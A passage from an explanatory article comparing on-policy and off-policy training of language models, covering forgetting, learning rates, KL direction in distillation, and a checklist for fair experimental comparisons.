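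The differences are large, but part of the drop in scores may not reflect a loss of ability. On AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary chat, the Llama model's win rate fell from 41.6% to 0.0% after SFT on Countdown. A score of zero suggests that the model was answering everyday requests as if they were number puzzles. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which forgotten abilities came back after a little retraining.

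They then removed features of GRPO one at a time. Dropping the penalty for moving away from the original model made little difference, except for the Llama models on IFEval. Models trained with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm without GRPO's comparison between answers, learned less but also forgot little.

The age of the text mattered more. In Self-SFT, the model trained for two epochs on correct answers it had written before training began, and it forgot a lot. In Iterative-SFT, it wrote new answers at the start of each epoch. It was then at least as accurate on the target task as with SFT on the 70B model's answers, and it forgot little or no more than with GRPO. Text less than an epoch old was therefore recent enough. Less repetition could also explain part of the benefit, since Self-SFT used every answer twice.

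### Changing one factor at a time

In all of these comparisons, the text and the target changed together. Distillation can keep the target fixed while the text changes, so Piskorz and colleagues could separately vary who wrote the text, the direction of KL, and the learning rate. They trained 1B Llama students with 8B Llama teachers on medical questions, science questions, and Countdown puzzles with three numbers. They ran each combination three times, with 150 updates of 32 answers per run and the loss computed over the full vocabulary. They measured forgetting on seven other benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, coding and instruction following.

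The best average accuracy over the three tasks was 72% with student text and 73% with teacher text. The direction of KL mattered much more. Accuracy was 71–73% with forward KL, for either text and at either learning rate, but ranged from 35% to 72% with reverse KL.

The averages hide some variation. The table gives accuracy on the medical questions. Piskorz and colleagues normally sampled student text at temperature 1 and teacher text at 0.5. The figures in brackets are from runs with these temperatures swapped.

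| Text and loss | Learning rate 1 × 10⁻⁵ | Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Student text, forward KL | 67.0% (66.7%) | 55.7% (63.0%) |
| Teacher text, forward KL | 68.2% (68.0%) | 62.8% (60.7%) |
| Student text, reverse KL | 69.3% (67.5%) | 59.3% (36.0%) |
| Teacher text, reverse KL | 5.7% (27.0%) | 46.0% (60.3%) |

At the low learning rate, only the last combination failed, as the reverse-KL gradients described earlier would suggest. Sampling the teacher at a higher temperature raised that combination's score by 21 points, although results varied a lot between runs. Someone who tested teacher text only with reverse KL would have concluded that off-policy data was useless for this task.

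Forgetting depended mainly on the learning rate. The average score on the seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at the low rate and fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at the high rate, whoever wrote the text. In a finer sweep on Countdown, students trained on teacher text forgot slightly less at nearly every learning rate. With forward KL, a developer could avoid most of the forgetting by using the low rate, with almost no loss of accuracy on the new task.

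The same pattern held for the claim that on-policy training changes fewer of a model's weights. At the low learning rate, 85–90% of weights barely moved, compared with 52–60% at the high rate, and the training text made little difference. Among the published models behind the original claim, Piskorz and colleagues found a median learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ for SFT and a tenth of that for reinforcement learning and preference training. Shenfeld and colleagues had found that low-precision arithmetic also contributes, because it rounds very small updates to zero.

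Other studies support the importance of the learning rate. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) trained very small models on English and then on Spanish until all of them reached the same loss on Spanish. Models fine-tuned at a lower learning rate forgot less English, even though they had learned Spanish equally well, but they needed more updates to reach that loss. Mixing in data that preserved the original model's behaviour allowed a higher rate without the extra forgetting.

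### From teacher text to student text in small steps

For the blended text mentioned earlier, Piskorz and colleagues computed the probability of each token *v* from a setting λ, then rescaled the results to sum to 1:

$$\pi_\lambda(v) \;\propto\; \pi_S(v)^{(1+\lambda)/2}\;\pi_T(v)^{(1-\lambda)/2}$$

At λ = −1 the text comes from the teacher, and at λ = 1 from the student. In the earlier example, the student gave 52 a probability of 0.5 and 42 a probability of 0.4, while the teacher gave them 0.01 and 0.98. At λ = 0, 52 has a probability of about 10% and 42 about 86%, if all other tokens are counted as one. Values above 1 exaggerate how the student differs from the teacher, and values below −1 exaggerate how the teacher differs from the student. The method limits this exaggeration to keep the text from becoming nonsense. At λ = 2, the odds of 52 against 42 rise from the student's 1.25 to 3.75,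 the maximum allowed.

With forward KL, accuracy on Countdown stayed above 80% over the range from −2 to 2, and varied by only 5.2 points at the low learning rate. With reverse KL at the same learning rate, text closer to the student's gave much better results. Forgetting changed little over the range for the Llama students. In a single set of runs with Qwen students at the high learning rate, text closer to the student's generally led to more forgetting.

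Similar final scores can come from very different training runs. When trained on student text with forward KL, the science and medical students wrote almost random tokens for a while before they recovered. The loss was low during this time because the teacher also spread its probability over many tokens after such text. After 50 updates, the science student still answered well at temperatures up to 0.7 but much worse at 1. The main tests used 0.5, so they would not have shown this problem.

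### Harder puzzles, later training and the teacher's language

On-policy text did have a clear advantage when Piskorz and colleagues tested the Countdown students on puzzles with four numbers instead of three. Students trained on their own text did 10–15% better than those trained on the teacher's, whichever direction of KL was used. This held for both pass@1 (the accuracy of a single attempt) and pass@10 (the share of puzzles solved at least once in ten attempts). On the original three-number puzzles, the direction of KL mattered more for pass@10. Forward KL gave clearly higher pass@10 than reverse KL even when pass@1 was about the same.

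The advantage on harder puzzles did not reliably last through further training. Piskorz and colleagues trained the same students for 300 updates of RLVR on four-number puzzles. Those distilled with reverse KL at the low learning rate improved quickly, and then their rewards collapsed. The students with the best final rewards had started near zero. They had been distilled on teacher text, with either forward KL at the low rate or reverse KL at the high rate. The best student after distillation can therefore be a poor starting point for RLVR. These results don't establish that teacher text is the better preparation, because the published curves show rewards on the training puzzles and all runs used one RLVR recipe.

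Another experiment tested whether students pick up a teacher's habits that are unrelated to the task. The teacher received a correct example and an instruction to reason in Spanish, and the student received neither. The student kept answering mostly in English when trained on its own text with reverse KL, but switched almost entirely to Spanish under the other three combinations. This is probably because the teacher still gives English continuations a reasonable probability after a half-finished English answer, and reverse KL does little to promote Spanish words that the student would hardly ever write. Each combination had only one run, but the differences were very large. On-policy distillation with reverse KL may therefore suit developers who want a student to learn a teacher's skill without its style.

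The study's main limits are that the students were small, at most 1.5B parameters, and the answers were short. The Llama teachers' answers averaged 94 to 135 tokens, but the main reason to expect on-policy text to help is that errors build up over long outputs. In one test with longer mathematical solutions, averaging 622 tokens, student text with reverse KL gave the best score at the low learning rate. The combinations' best scores ranged from 53.3% to 59.0%. Each combination had one run, and Piskorz and colleagues picked the best checkpoint using the test problems, so the result is only suggestive. Forgetting again varied with the learning rate.

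### Where the studies conflict

The studies mostly agree on generalisation. Students trained on text they wrote themselves did better both when Chu and colleagues changed the rules of a task and when Piskorz and colleagues made a task harder. The Piskorz result is better evidence that the training text caused the difference, although it comes from one kind of puzzle.

Studies have found that reinforcement learning protects against forgetting and that on-policy distillation does not. These findings are compatible because the two methods have different targets. Reinforcement learning trains a model towards a better selection of its own answers, which keeps it close to where it started. Distillation trains a student to copy a teacher, and a student that does this well ends up about equally far from its starting point, whichever text it trained on.

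The learning rate can't explain the whole gap between SFT and reinforcement learning either. Chen and colleagues apparently trained their smaller models at a rate of 1 × 10⁻⁴ with every method, twice the high rate in the distillation study, and those models lost at most 1.6 points with GRPO.

The studies conflict on whether SFT with a low learning rate can reduce forgetting and still learn the target task well. Chen and colleagues found that a lower rate reduced forgetting in Self-SFT but left accuracy on the target task too low, even after ten epochs instead of two. Piskorz and colleagues, who used forward KL on teacher text, found that a lower rate barely reduced target accuracy. One plausible reason is that a teacher's full probabilities contain more information than single written answers, so the student can learn enough from smaller steps. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) reports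 that, in experiments taken from a later paper led by Shenfeld, tuning the learning rate and batch size changes the apparent gap between SFT and on-policy methods. A published gap may therefore partly reflect how carefully the researchers tuned SFT.

Results also conflict on whether distance from the original model predicts forgetting. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 (an R² of 0.27). Their 1B Llama model moved further with GRPO on Countdown (a KL of 70.6) than with Self-SFT on MMLU (39.3), yet it lost nothing with GRPO and 34.6 points with Self-SFT. Pooling tasks with such different typical distances weakens any correlation, but there were also exceptions within a single task. On MMLU, a Qwen model forgot more with Self-SFT than with SFT on the 70B model's answers, even though it moved only a third as far.

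Self-SFT also fits the theory poorly. In the earlier example, keeping only the original model's correct answers gives exactly the closest perfect policy, so training on them should cause little forgetting. The model probably overshot that policy, since it trained twice on a few samples per prompt at a high learning rate. If so, forgetting depends as much on how far training actually moves a model as on how close the ideal solution is.

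### A checklist for a fair comparison

1. **Change one thing.** Use the same prompts, target and loss for both kinds of text. Start from the same checkpoint too, because longer pre-training can make a model forget more, as *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) describes. For an agent, record separately who wrote the history and who wrote the action.
2. **Sweep the learning rate for each method.** Try at least four values that differ by a factor of ten overall, and compare forgetting between runs with equal accuracy on the new task. In the distillation study, someone who tested teacher text only at the high rate and student text only at the low one would have credited student text with preventing a loss of more than ten points.
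3. **Give both methods equal compute.** Count the generation of answers and the teacher's scoring, and let the off-policy method use what it saves on more answers or epochs. The number of prompts is a poor measure of the budget. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II*, trained a 1.5B student with fresh rollouts on a single mathematics problem, and it reached 68.5% after 300 updates, compared with 69.8% for training on about 17,000 problems.
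4. **Include stored student text.** Semi-OPD often did at least as well as fresh rollouts, so a comparison of only teacher text and fresh student text can miss the best option.
5. **Test on harder problems.** Choose them before training, and make them need more steps or follow a changed rule. Check whether wrong answers come from bad reasoning or from using the old format.
6. **Report pass@1 and pass@*k*.** With *n* attempts at a problem, *c* of them correct, the estimate of pass@*k* is $1 - \binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. Two correct answers in 20 attempts give a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@10 of 76%. Use the sampling temperature that the model will have in use.
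7. **Test old abilities one by one.** In the distillation study, the high learning rate hurt general knowledge, coding and instruction following, while scores for truthfulness and social bias rose slightly in most cases, so the average understated the damage. Include safety and ordinary chat, and read some of the outputs.
8. **Repeat the training.** Three runs per method are a reasonable minimum. Pick checkpoints on problems that are not in the final test. If reinforcement learning will follow, run at least a short version of it before choosing between the students.
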